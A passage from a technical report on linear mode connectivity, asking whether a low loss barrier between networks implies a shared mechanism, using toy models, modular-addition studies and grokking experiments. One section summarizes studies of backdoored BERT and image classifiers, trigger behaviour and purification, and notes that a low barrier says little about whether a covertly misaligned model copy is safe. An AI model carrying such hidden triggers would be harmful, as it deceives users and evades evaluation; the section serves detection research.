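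### A real difference or a failed search

These results show why any claim that networks are connected "up to symmetry" is hard to test. To refute Conjecture 1, one must find two networks with the same mechanism and show that no symmetry removes the barrier between them. Using the conjecture to infer that two networks have different mechanisms also requires ruling out every symmetry. An exhaustive search over symmetries is possible only for tiny networks, and Ainsworth and colleagues call the related conjecture by Entezari and colleagues "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width.

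This matters because search methods do miss good solutions. On the vision transformers, weight matching left barriers of 0.36 and 0.69 even when it could use rotations, and learned matching removed them. Theus and colleagues found that the two methods chose almost the same orders for neurons and heads, and that small adjustments to the rotation accounted for most of the difference. A better search might also remove the barrier of 0.41 between the GPT-2 models, or that barrier might reflect a real difference between them.

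*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* documents other cases where matching fails in image classifiers. The paper matched two VGG-16 networks at the end of training and applied the same neuron order to copies saved earlier in training. This reduced the error barrier from about 70% to between 3% and 8% at every stage. But weight matching applied directly to the saved copies found no good order for those from before about 80 passes through the data. It also failed on *pruned* networks, with most of their weights removed, even though the order found for the full networks worked on them. Weight matching relies on large weights, which appear later in training.

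Another experiment in the paper used three separately trained networks, A, B and C. It reordered the units of A and B to match C, then measured the barrier between A and B. This barrier was much higher than when the paper matched A directly to B, although it shrank as the networks became wider. The same two networks can therefore look connected or disconnected depending on which reasonable alignment one chooses.

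The experiment also matters for sorting networks into basins, as Juneja and colleagues did with BERT. In a basin, each network must have a single position in weight space that connects it to all the others. Most evidence for connectivity after reordering comes from pairs of networks, and a network may need a different order for each partner. The paper calls the pairwise version *weak* connectivity and the single-order version *strong* connectivity. It finds some support for the strong version in very wide networks and does not treat a failed search as evidence for or against either version.

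Even a match that leaves every neuron in place is ambiguous. Kwok and colleagues got this result for vision transformers and BERT copies that had started from identical weights. The neurons may already have been in the best order, but Ainsworth and colleagues' algorithm starts from the existing order and changes one layer at a time, so it could also have missed a better order that required changing several layers at once. Juneja and colleagues acknowledged a similar doubt about their BERT copies. It also applies to the barriers between the RoBERTa copies, which did not track the copies' HANS scores.

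### Shuffled copies as a control

A researcher can test a matching method by shuffling the neurons of a trained network and using the method to align the shuffled copy with the original. The correct alignment is known and the two networks compute the same function, so any barrier left after matching means the search failed.

Ainsworth and colleagues ran this control a few times, and weight matching recovered the original neuron order exactly after three or four passes over the layers. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) repeated it with a five-layer network with random weights and with VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet. Weight matching and the paper's own method both recovered every neuron's position. Another method did not recover the order exactly for any of the three networks, so a barrier that remained after using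 that method would be especially hard to interpret.

This control is easy to pass, because every neuron in an exact copy has a perfect match. Separately trained networks lack such perfect matches, and weight matching passes the control but fails on the pruned and partly trained networks. A harder version would train a copy further on new data orders and then shuffle its neurons. If the copy had no barrier with the original before shuffling, the researcher would know that an order that removes the barrier exists, even though the neurons no longer match exactly. Gradually increasing the extra training would show how different two networks can become before the search fails.

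For transformers, the control should apply a random rotation as well as a shuffle. Shuffling one of the BERT copies before matching would show whether the algorithm returns to the original order from a different starting point. If it did, the unchanged order that Kwok and colleagues found would be more convincing.

Entezari and colleagues compared the barriers between shuffled copies of one network with those between separately trained networks. The barriers were similar, as one would expect if both came from neuron order. Ainsworth and colleagues object that separately trained networks could have barriers of the same size even if no reordering could remove them. Only finding a reordering that removes the barrier can rule this out.

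### Giving neurons fixed roles

A more radical solution is to design networks whose neurons cannot easily be swapped, so that no search is needed. One method fixes some of the weights at random values that are the same in every training run and trains only the rest. If each neuron has different fixed weights, swapping two neurons generally changes the network's function. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* shows that this may not be enough, because some swaps may still leave the network's outputs unchanged on the inputs that actually occur.

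For example, suppose the four input values are always $(s,s,t,t)$. One neuron is connected only to the first and fourth values, and another only to the second and third. Swapping their weights is impossible because their connections differ. But each neuron receives both $s$ and $t$, so in one training run the first neuron may learn to use $s$ and the second $t$, while in another run they learn the reverse. The two networks can compute the same function on all the data and still have a barrier between them. An alignment method that uses only exact symmetries of the architecture would not remove this barrier.

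The neurons keep their roles more reliably if swapping them would require larger weights. Suppose the inputs are instead $(s,\,0.1s,\,t,\,0.1t)$. The first neuron can read $s$ with a weight of 1, but needs a weight of 10 to read $t$ at the same strength. The reverse is true of the second neuron. Weight decay favours small weights, so separate training runs will tend to give $s$ to the first neuron and $t$ to the second. The paper calls neurons *identifiable* when they take on the same roles across runs. It also proves that a ReLU layer's features mix almost linearly between two networks, without any alignment, if the fixed weights are much larger than the trained ones.

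Networks of this kind would allow a cleaner test of whether a low barrier is necessary. One could train several of them on images with the same planted cue, check that they share their invariances, and look for barriers. Neuron order would be unlikely to explain any that appeared. However, strong fixed weights also restrict what the networks can learn. The paper proves that a two-layer network cannot represent some functions if its trained weights stay small compared with its fixed ones, so the test's results might not apply to ordinary networks.

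## When linearly connected networks use different mechanisms

Although a barrier can separate two networks that work in the same way, there can also be no barrier between two networks that work differently. A single such barrier-free pair would show that a low barrier is not sufficient for a shared mechanism, and two weights are enough to build such a pair.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose each training example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both equal the label $y$, which is +1 or −1 equally often. A model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its loss is the mean squared error. Model A has weights (1, 0), so it uses only the first feature. Model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only the second. Let $t$ be B's share of the mixture, so the model at position $t$ has weights $(1-t,\,t)$. On every training example it predicts

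$$(1-t)\,y+t\,y=y.$$

The training loss is therefore zero at every point on the line.

Now replace the second feature with noise $n$ that is independent of the label and has mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction becomes $(1-t)y+tn$, which misses the label by $t(y-n)$. Because $y$ and $n$ are independent and each has a mean square of 1, the mean squared error is

$$t^2(1+1)=2t^2.$$

The noise has no effect on A, but it gives the midpoint model an error of 0.5 and B an error of 2, which is worse than always predicting 0. If the noise is always +1 or −1 and only the sign of the prediction matters, accuracy is 100% when $t$ is below one half and 50% when $t$ is above it. The training loss is constant along the line from A to B, even though the model switches from using one feature to using the other.

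This pair shows that linear connectivity is not sufficient for two networks to share a mechanism, in any of the three senses. On a diagnostic set where the second feature always has the wrong sign, A is always right and B is always wrong. Scrambling the second feature affects B but not A, so their invariances differ. They also use different inputs, so they perform different computations.

The pair has exact layerwise linear feature connectivity too, meaning that its features mix in the same proportions as its weights. The model's only layer outputs the prediction, and for any input

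$$(1-t)x_1+t\,x_2=(1-t)f_A(x)+t\,f_B(x).$$

The scale factor $c$ is 1 throughout, even on the noisy data.

Adding a hidden layer does not change the result. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-w\cdot x)$, and outputs the first minus the second, which equals $w\cdot x$. If A has $w=(1,0)$ and B has $w=(0,1)$, then A, B and every network on the line between them have identical hidden features on every training example. The midpoint network's hidden features can differ from the average of A's and B's only when the two cues disagree. For the input (1, −1), A's hidden features are 1 and 0 and B's are 0 and 1, but the midpoint network's are both 0 instead of 1/2.

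Layerwise linear feature connectivity therefore does not guarantee a shared mechanism. It describes how two networks' features combine on a particular dataset, whatever those features represent. Zhou and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, because the property held approximately between networks fine-tuned for different tasks.

### How often the exception arises

Lubana and colleagues anticipated this example. They note that one can interpolate between any two solutions of a system of linear equations, whatever mechanisms the solutions use. They expect the exception to matter little in practice, because a network trained with several equally simple cues will learn them all.

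Gradient descent on the two-feature data supports this argument. The error depends only on $w_1+w_2$, so every training step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. Training ends at (½, ½) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (0.6, 0.4) if it starts from (0.1, −0.1). Reaching A would require starting weights that already differ by 1, so small random starting weights produce models that use both features about equally.

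The argument fails when the networks have seen different data, as when one is pretrained and then fine-tuned while the other is trained only on the fine-tuning data. If the second feature is noise during pretraining, the pretrained model learns the weights (1, 0). Fine-tuning on data where both features are correct doesn't change these weights, because the error is already zero. A model trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data ends near (½, ½). The two models are linearly connected on that data, but when the second feature is scrambled, the pretrained model has an error of 0 and the other has an error of about 0.5.

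Larger networks also contain linear systems. If two networks differ only in their last layer, the usual classification loss is convex along the line between them, so the barrier is zero on every dataset. Retraining only the last layer, one of the baselines in Lubana and colleagues' experiments, therefore cannot create a barrier with the original network, however much it changes the network's reliance on a cue. This shows that the exception can occur in practice, but not how often it applies to networks with all their layers trained.

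Lanzillotta and Hofmann prove a more general version of the example. Moving from A to B changes the weights by (−1, 1), which has no effect on an input whose two features are equal. Similarly, a change to a layer's weights, however large, leaves the network's outputs on a dataset unchanged if it gives zero when multiplied by every input the layer receives from that dataset. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, such changes made up at most 7% of the dimensions of the second and third layers' weights. The share rose to between 16% and 64% when they also counted changes that alter a layer's sums but cancel out or disappear before the output, as long as no neuron switches on or off. Connected networks therefore have plenty of room to differ on new data, though whether training produces such networks is a separate question.

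### What a small barrier can hide

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, each on different data, usually separate halves of one dataset. They then measured loss and accuracy on test images along the line between the two copies' weights.

Loss and accuracy sometimes gave opposite impressions. The table shows results for networks trained on halves of CIFAR-10. Batch size is the number of images per training step, and the last column compares the interpolated network with the average of the two endpoints.

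| Network | Batch size | Loss barrier | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | 32 | 0.00 | −16.2 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,024 | 1.01 | −2.9 |
| VGG-11 | 1,024 | 0.00 | −1.2 |
| VGG-19 | 1,024 | 0.27 | −24.6 |

Hepburn and colleagues attribute the first row to overfitting. An overfitted network is very confident in its wrong answers, which gives it a high test loss. Interpolation can reduce this confidence, and the resulting drop in loss can hide the increase from new mistakes. In a related experiment with separately initialized networks, the test loss was flat in the middle of the line, while accuracy on the training images fell by about 80%.

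They also trained networks on satellite images taken at different wavelengths of light and tested them on a mixture of both. Barriers were close to zero, but performance fell by up to 15% between the endpoints, with larger drops when the wavelengths were further apart. Networks trained on different wavelengths plausibly learn different features, so these pairs may have different mechanisms despite the low barrier. However, a pair is connected only in a weak sense if its midpoint performs much worse than its endpoints. A convincing counterexample to sufficiency would need both a low loss barrier and stable accuracy between the endpoints.

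The angle between two networks' weight vectors is a poor substitute for measuring the barrier between them. Some linearly connected networks with simple, fully connected layers had weight vectors almost at right angles, while deeper ResNet and VGG networks could have a barrier even when the angle between them was no larger than between shallower ones that were linearly connected. The angle is also poor evidence about mechanisms. The weight vectors of A and B in the two-feature example are at right angles, but so are those of two networks that compute the same thing with entirely different neurons.

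The last finding is directly relevant to whether connected networks behave alike. When two ResNet-22 networks from the same basin both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong answer about 81% of the time, compared with 56% for networks with different random starts. For VGG-11 the figures were 82% and 60%. These percentages follow from the paper's rates of shared and differing errors. However, the "same basin" networks were all blends of the same two trained networks, taken from points on the line between them. They would probably have shared many errors even if those two networks had used different cues. A fairer test would compare many separately trained networks from one basin.

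Juneja and colleagues' BERT copies come closer to that test. Even the copies in the large cluster, which were better connected to one another than to the small cluster, varied widely in how strongly they resisted the word-matching heuristic.

### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Research on averaging weights provides indirect evidence of the same diversity. *Model soups* are averages of several copies of a pretrained model, each fine-tuned separately on the same task. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) summarizes several studies in which averaging such copies improved performance on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. If the copies had made exactly the same predictions for the same reasons, averaging them would have helped little. A related method, WiSE-FT, averages a pretrained model with its fine-tuned copy, and the two can perform quite differently when the data change.

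These gains do not require different mechanisms, though, because averaging could also help copies that all use the same cues but make slightly different random errors.

Recent work also interpolates between language models that behave visibly differently. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes the weights of an "Instruct" model with those of a "Thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, and cites linear mode connectivity as justification. If the mixtures are useful, that would suggest that two models can behave very differently without a barrier between them. However, these two models may use much of the same internal computation and differ mainly in how long they reason.

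Backdoored models provide a clearer test because we know how they differ from clean ones. A *backdoor* is planted behavior that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, but leaves it behaving normally on ordinary inputs. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One copy was clean, and the other five each had a different backdoor. The researchers then averaged the weights of the clean copy with those of each backdoored copy in turn. The middle columns show how often each network gave the attacker's answer to triggered reviews, which the clean copy sometimes did through ordinary classification errors.

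| Trigger | Clean copy | Backdoored copy | Midpoint | Midpoint accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 8.6% | 100% | 59.3% | 93.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 3.8% | 100% | 34.7% | 92.8% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 16.8% | 95.7% | 38.5% | 93.1% |
| Substituted synonyms | 21.5% | 97.9% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Words associated with one label | 41.4% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 92.8% |

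The backdoored copies were between 91.9% and 92.8% accurate on ordinary reviews, so averaging did not reduce their accuracy. Yet the endpoints responded very differently to the trigger. Averaging all five backdoored copies without the clean one also gave 92.9% accuracy, even though each had learned a different trigger.

This is the best evidence here that networks trained in the ordinary way can be connected and still have different invariances, but Arora and colleagues measured accuracy rather than loss, and only at the average rather than along the whole line. Entezari and colleagues found that the midpoint was almost always the worst point in their image classifiers, but nobody has established this for backdoored copies of BERT.

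A backdoored copy may classify ordinary reviews the same way as a clean one but have an extra response that ordinary reviews never activate. For rare-word triggers, part of the change could lie in weights that matter only when those words appear, much like the weights attached to a pixel that is always black. In contrast, the heuristics of the BERT copies with different HANS scores affected how they processed ordinary sentence pairs, and these copies did have barriers in ordinary loss. Low barriers may therefore be weak evidence against a dormant mechanism but stronger evidence against a difference in how networks handle ordinary inputs.

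The same doubt applies to a language model fine-tuned to behave well and a copy fine-tuned to misbehave only in certain situations. No published study appears to have measured the loss barrier between an aligned and a misaligned copy of one model. The backdoor results suggest that a low barrier on ordinary text would be weak evidence that both copies were safe.

### Scoring the line on altered inputs

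A stronger test is to evaluate the networks along the line on counterfactual inputs, in which a suspected cue is changed and everything else is left alone. In the two-feature example, scrambling the second feature distinguishes A from B, which no amount of ordinary data can do because the features always agree.

The barrier can still fail to show the difference. On the scrambled data, the straight-line reference between A's loss of 0 and B's loss of 2 is $2t$. The actual loss, $2t^2$, never exceeds it, so the barrier is zero. The plain-average version gives a barrier of 1, but only because the endpoints differ. It is more useful to check whether performance on each altered dataset stays level along the line, as mechanistic connectivity requires.

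*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a case where changing the inputs did reveal a barrier. One network was trained normally and the other to resist tiny image changes designed to cause mistakes. Along a path trained to keep the loss on unaltered images low, that loss had no barrier, but the loss on altered images did. The path was not a straight line, so this result doesn't test whether linearly connected networks must share mechanisms.

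Min and colleagues tested networks along straight lines in weight space between backdoored image classifiers and copies fine-tuned to remove the backdoor. The test images contained the backdoor trigger, and an error was counted whenever the attack failed, so error was near 0 for the backdoored networks and near 100% for the repaired ones. It rose steeply in between, which they describe as a barrier between separate basins.

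That label depends on what counts as an error. For one repair method, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time around the midpoint. If a failed attack counts as the error, the error there was at least 98%, compared with a straight-line reference of about 50%, so there is a large barrier under this report's definition as well. But if a successful attack counts as the error, the curve lies far below its reference over most of the line. Neither version shows whether the two networks have a barrier on ordinary images, and a test of sufficiency requires measuring that.

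The shape of the curve is more informative. That repair method, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, fine-tunes the network on real triggered images with correct labels. Networks repaired by other methods also stopped responding to the trigger. On triggered images, the lines between them and the exactly purified network showed no barrier, so the networks looked alike even on those inputs. But when Min and colleagues briefly retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger, the attack succeeded only about 2% of the time on average against exactly purified ResNet-18 networks. Against networks repaired by two of the best other methods, its success rate rose by more than 80 percentage points.

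There were already signs of this difference along the lines back to the backdoored network. With the other methods, the attack regained a success rate of more than 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, the success rate stayed low until that share passed about 80%. Min and colleagues then designed a repair method that uses reconstructed triggers instead of the real ones and computes its training gradients at a point partway along this line. It kept the attack's success rate below 5% on average after ResNet-18 networks were retrained. An existing method that used the same reconstructed triggers, but not the intermediate point, was less resistant. This suggests that the line contains information about dormant mechanisms that the endpoints' behaviour does not reveal.

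Tests of this kind need little computing time. Scoring 11 points on a line for ordinary data and five suspected cues takes only 66 evaluations. But someone must first suspect the right cues and be able to change each one separately, which is harder. Lubana and colleagues could do both because they had planted the cues, and they suggest using generative models to alter natural images. Min and colleagues needed both the trigger and the original backdoored network.

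Once suitable altered inputs exist, testing the two endpoint networks on them directly is also simpler than interpolating. If only one fails, the networks use different mechanisms, and interpolation is unnecessary. Testing the networks along the line between them is useful mainly when both endpoints pass and the remaining concern is a mechanism that one of them could easily recover.

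## Tests on tasks whose algorithm is known

Altering cues and triggers can show that two networks depend on different inputs, but not that they carry out different steps. To test whether networks share an algorithm, researchers need a task where they can work out a network's steps from its weights and activations. The best-studied example is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. Hours on a clock work this way with $p=12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

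There are only $p^2$ possible questions, so researchers can check a network on all of them. Two networks that get every question right may still use different methods, and a loss barrier between them might reveal the difference.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo $p=59$. They mostly analyzed networks that place the numbers around a circle, with the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$, called the circle's *frequency*, determines how far apart consecutive numbers are. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

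The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Adding angles this way requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other, and a transformer's attention can do the multiplication.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and uses the direction of the average from the circle's centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their average lies in the direction 15°, halfway between them. Doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the right answer. For some pairs the formula gives the opposite direction, but doubling removes the ambiguity, because 195° doubled is 390°, or 30° again. The scores are

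$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the distance from the average to the centre. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre. The average then has no direction, so one circle is not enough. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 100% for all six circles together.

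A network can double an angle using only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because $|\cos s|-|\sin s|$ is close to $\cos 2s$. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons do this together. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area approximates an integral equal to $\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$. They confirmed this account in another 150 transformers.

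### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues use two measures to classify networks automatically. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between two gradients, which describe how a score responds to small changes in the first number's representation and in the second's. In the Pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the sum of the two representations, so the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one representation depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ.

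*Distance irrelevance* is the standard deviation of the right answer's score among questions with the same $a-b$, averaged over all values of $a-b$ and divided by the standard deviation over all questions. A low value means that $a-b$ largely determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts. Values are typically between 0 and 0.4 for Pizza networks and between 0.4 and 1 for Clock networks.

| Example network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
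|---|---|---|
| Pizza (constant attention) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Clock (ordinary attention) | 0.33 | 0.85 |

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues replaced each attention matrix $M$ with $rM+(1-r)J$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones. The attention rate $r$ runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Networks with low rates mostly learned the Pizza and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock, with a sharp transition between them. The transition occurred at higher rates in wider networks. They suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. After several tries, they obtained a Pizza network even with ordinary attention at a width of 1,024, eight times their default.

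Not every network fits one of these labels. A network may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular representations, and the share was lower for deeper transformers.

### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are different algorithms, arguing that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves one. They also found that the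 number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of $p$ in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

They compare the procedure to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same procedure, and the networks need not be identical in detail.

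Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that the two kinds of network even represent the numbers in the same way. They grouped hidden neurons by frequency and examined each neuron's sum before ReLU, which is approximately

$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\chi).$$

The phases $\varphi$ and $\chi$ shift the neuron's response to each number. If they are equal, the sum depends only on the two points added together, as in the Pizza algorithm, and plotting the neurons' responses to all questions gives a flat disc. If the phases are independent, the plot is a torus (the surface of a ring), which needs four dimensions.

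Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs in both a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In hundreds of their own networks, the phases were very similar whether attention was ordinary or constant. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, formed toruses instead.

This is good evidence that the released Clock network does not compute a pure sum of angles before its hidden neurons, but weaker evidence that nothing else differs. In the paper's appendix, gradient symmetricity still separates networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention, although some networks overlap. Two networks can therefore share a disc and still respond differently to changes in each input. Yip and colleagues also complicate the Pizza label, reporting that the overall scores of supposed Pizza networks are closer to the Clock formula because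 extra circles at twice the main frequencies compensate for the Pizza's weakness on opposite numbers.

### A line between two frequencies

Networks that run the same version of the algorithm can still use different frequencies. We can see how this affects the straight line between their weights by studying a network whose weights we can write down.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives weights that solve modular addition in a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their sums instead of applying ReLU. With a single frequency and constant factors left out, a neuron's sum $h$ and its output weight $v$ for the answer $c$ are

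$$h=\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\chi),\qquad v=\cos(wc+\varphi+\chi).$$

Each neuron has its own random phases $\varphi$ and $\chi$, and the network's score for $c$ is the average of $h^2v$ over its neurons. Squaring $h$ produces several terms, including $\cos(w(a+b)+\varphi+\chi)$. Multiplying this term by $v$ gives $\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))$ plus a term that still contains random phases. All the terms with random phases average out in a wide network, so its score is

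$$f(c)\approx\tfrac12\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

This is half the Clock score.

The rest of this calculation is this report's own. Let networks A and B each have one frequency and independent random phases, and let $t$ be B's share of the mixture. In the network at position $t$, each neuron contributes

$$\big[(1-t)h_A+t\,h_B\big]^2\big[(1-t)v_A+t\,v_B\big].$$

Multiplying out gives $(1-t)^3h_A^2v_A$, $t^3h_B^2v_B$ and four mixed terms. Every mixed term contains a factor from one network whose random phases nothing else cancels, so it averages to zero. That leaves

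$$f_t(c)\approx(1-t)^3f_A(c)+t^3f_B(c),$$

with noise that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. The coefficients are powers of the mixing shares, as in the wide image classifiers that connect without reordering. The power is three for two layers of weights because squaring counts the first layer twice.

At the midpoint both coefficients are 1/8, so the right answer's score falls from 1/2 in each original network to 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. It is still the highest score, there and everywhere else on the line, because $f_A$ and $f_B$ both peak at $c=a+b$. Accuracy therefore stays at 100% if the networks are wide enough. With $p=59$, one frequency and random phases, the required width is roughly 20,000 neurons. Gromov found that trained networks need fewer, because training arranges the phases better than random sampling would.

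### Accuracy without a barrier, loss with one

Whether the loss has a barrier depends on the choice of loss and on how large the scores are. The table gives results for $p=59$ and frequencies 1 and 8, in the limit of infinite width. For squared error, we sum over the 59 possible answers, with a target score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and scale the outputs to minimize the endpoint error. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss.

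| Measure | A and B | Midpoint | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.018 |
| Cross-entropy, right answer scores 10 at the endpoints | 2.02 | 2.29 | about 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, right answer scores 100 at the endpoints | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

In the last row, the midpoint network is much better than either original. In A, the nearest wrong answer scores 99.4% as much as the right one. At the midpoint this falls to 84%, because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is further away on the other. There is a small barrier about an eighth of the way from each end, where one network's scores have shrunk but the other's add very little.

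If A and B have the same frequency, the midpoint's scores are a quarter of the originals. Reordering B's neurons can largely remove the resulting barrier if B is wide, because B then has a neuron with nearly the same phases as each neuron in A. If the frequencies differ, reordering cannot restore the scores. For any pair of neurons, the mixed terms for the right answer average to zero over all questions, so the right answer's average score at the midpoint is always a quarter of the original. Rescaling neurons does not change this. The barrier in squared error is therefore at least about $1/p$, or 0.017, whatever the order.

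The interpretation of this pair depends on whether the frequency is part of the algorithm. If "add the angles" is one algorithm at any frequency, A and B share it, yet no reordering removes the barrier in squared error. This counts against the claim that a low barrier is necessary for a shared algorithm. If the frequency is part of the algorithm, A and B use different algorithms even though accuracy is perfect along the whole line, which counts against the claim that a low barrier is sufficient, at least when the barrier is measured in accuracy.

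The pair does not refute Conjecture 1, which concerns networks with near-zero loss. A network that uses a single frequency has a squared error close to 1. Its cross-entropy can approach zero if the scores are large enough, but the barrier then approaches zero too. Gromov's full solution brings the squared error close to zero, but it uses every frequency. Two such networks differ only in their phases and in the number of neurons per frequency, so reordering the neurons should remove most of the barrier between them.

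### Barriers measured during grokking

Small networks trained on arithmetic often show *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new questions correctly only much later. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) studied this delay by copying a network partway through training, changing the copy's weight decay for 500 steps, and then training it as before. They measured the test-loss barrier between the copy and the original when each had reached 95% test accuracy, using the straight-line definition and 51 points on the line.

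The experiment used 70 training runs and 239,260 copies on three tasks. The tasks were addition with $p=67$, determining whether two numbers are both odd or both even, and determining whether three particular bits in a list of 50 contain an odd number of ones. On all three, the barrier fell towards zero as the change in weight decay came later. Late changes no longer led to a solution across a barrier, although stronger weight decay still made a network generalize sooner.

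This extends the earlier branching experiments to a period in which test accuracy is still at chance, so a network can settle into a basin well before it generalizes to unseen examples. On the addition task, barriers were already low early in the delay. In another addition experiment, with $p=97$ and a different penalty on the weights, the barrier in test loss was near zero for most of the delay, while the barrier in training loss was high at first and collapsed later. The barrier can therefore depend on whether the loss is measured on training or test data, even on a task with one correct rule.

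All the pairs shared their training up to the change, so Lin and Wang's results cannot separate the effect of shared training from that of a shared algorithm. Checking which frequencies each copy uses would help. If the copies with high barriers used different frequencies from the original, and those with low barriers used the same ones, the barrier would reflect a specific difference in how the networks compute the answer.

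Independently trained networks can at least be joined by curved paths. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, found such paths between pairs of transformers trained on addition with $p=97$. In ten repetitions, loss along the paths stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. Like other curved paths, these are not evidence that the networks share an algorithm.

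### Shared computations in unrelated weights

Networks with very different weights can carry out the same computation. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for a network's *algorithmic core*, a small set of directions in its activations that is both sufficient and necessary for the task. The first test used three transformers trained separately to predict a random sequence with four states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

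The three networks' weights had almost no similarity. Each network's 64-dimensional hidden state contained a 3-dimensional core. Removing the core reduced accuracy to chance, while keeping only the core preserved accuracy. The cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but after a change of coordinates, their contents had an average correlation of about 0.99. Each core's step-to-step changes also matched the rule that generated the sequence. This is strong evidence of a shared algorithm, which a comparison of the raw weights would not have revealed.

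Schiffman's results on addition with $p=53$ were less uniform. Three separately trained transformers all learned the same general method, representing adding 1 as a rotation, but they used different sets of frequencies. The ambiguity in the calculation above therefore also occurs in trained models.

Training for ten times as long brought the networks closer to using all 26 possible frequencies, as long as weight decay continued. Schiffman explains that spreading the computation over every frequency gives the same result with smaller weights. If the calculation for squared activations also holds for transformers, alignment should remove barriers between separately trained networks more easily as the networks come to share more frequencies. Measuring barriers throughout such a run would test this.

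Researchers can also compare networks by how they respond to further training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, briefly tripled the weight decay of transformers learning addition with $p=97$ and recorded how their test loss changed. The response was highly repeatable for a given network. Fifteen measurements of a network's weights, activations and gradients helped predict the response within a training run, but did not reliably identify networks from other runs that would respond in the same way. They reduced the matching error by 16.1%, but 30% of control trials, with the relevant information shuffled between runs, did at least as well.

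Truong also points out that two networks on the same low-loss path can respond differently to further training, and that networks can respond similarly without being connected by such a path. A measurement that tracks one network well through training may therefore not show whether two separate networks are alike.

### Measuring a barrier between Clock and Pizza

Neither Zhong et al. nor Moisescu-Pareja et al. measured loss barriers between Clock and Pizza networks. Doing so would take little compute, but the comparison has to control for architecture and frequency.

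The attention rate is part of a network's architecture, so interpolating between a network with constant attention and one with ordinary attention would change more than the weights. Both networks should have the same rate, close to the transition, where training may produce either algorithm. Researchers could train many copies from different random starts, classify them with the two measures, and record their frequencies.

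Relabelling the numbers can make two networks' frequencies match. Because 59 is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant $m$ (and keeping the remainder) is reversible and preserves all sums. Rearranging a network's input and output weights to match the new labels gives an equally accurate copy, with frequency $mk$ wherever the original had $k$. A network with three main frequencies can have any of 3,654 combinations, which relabelling groups into 126 types. If all types are equally common, pairing each of 30 Clock networks with each of 30 Pizza networks would give about seven pairs whose frequencies can be matched.

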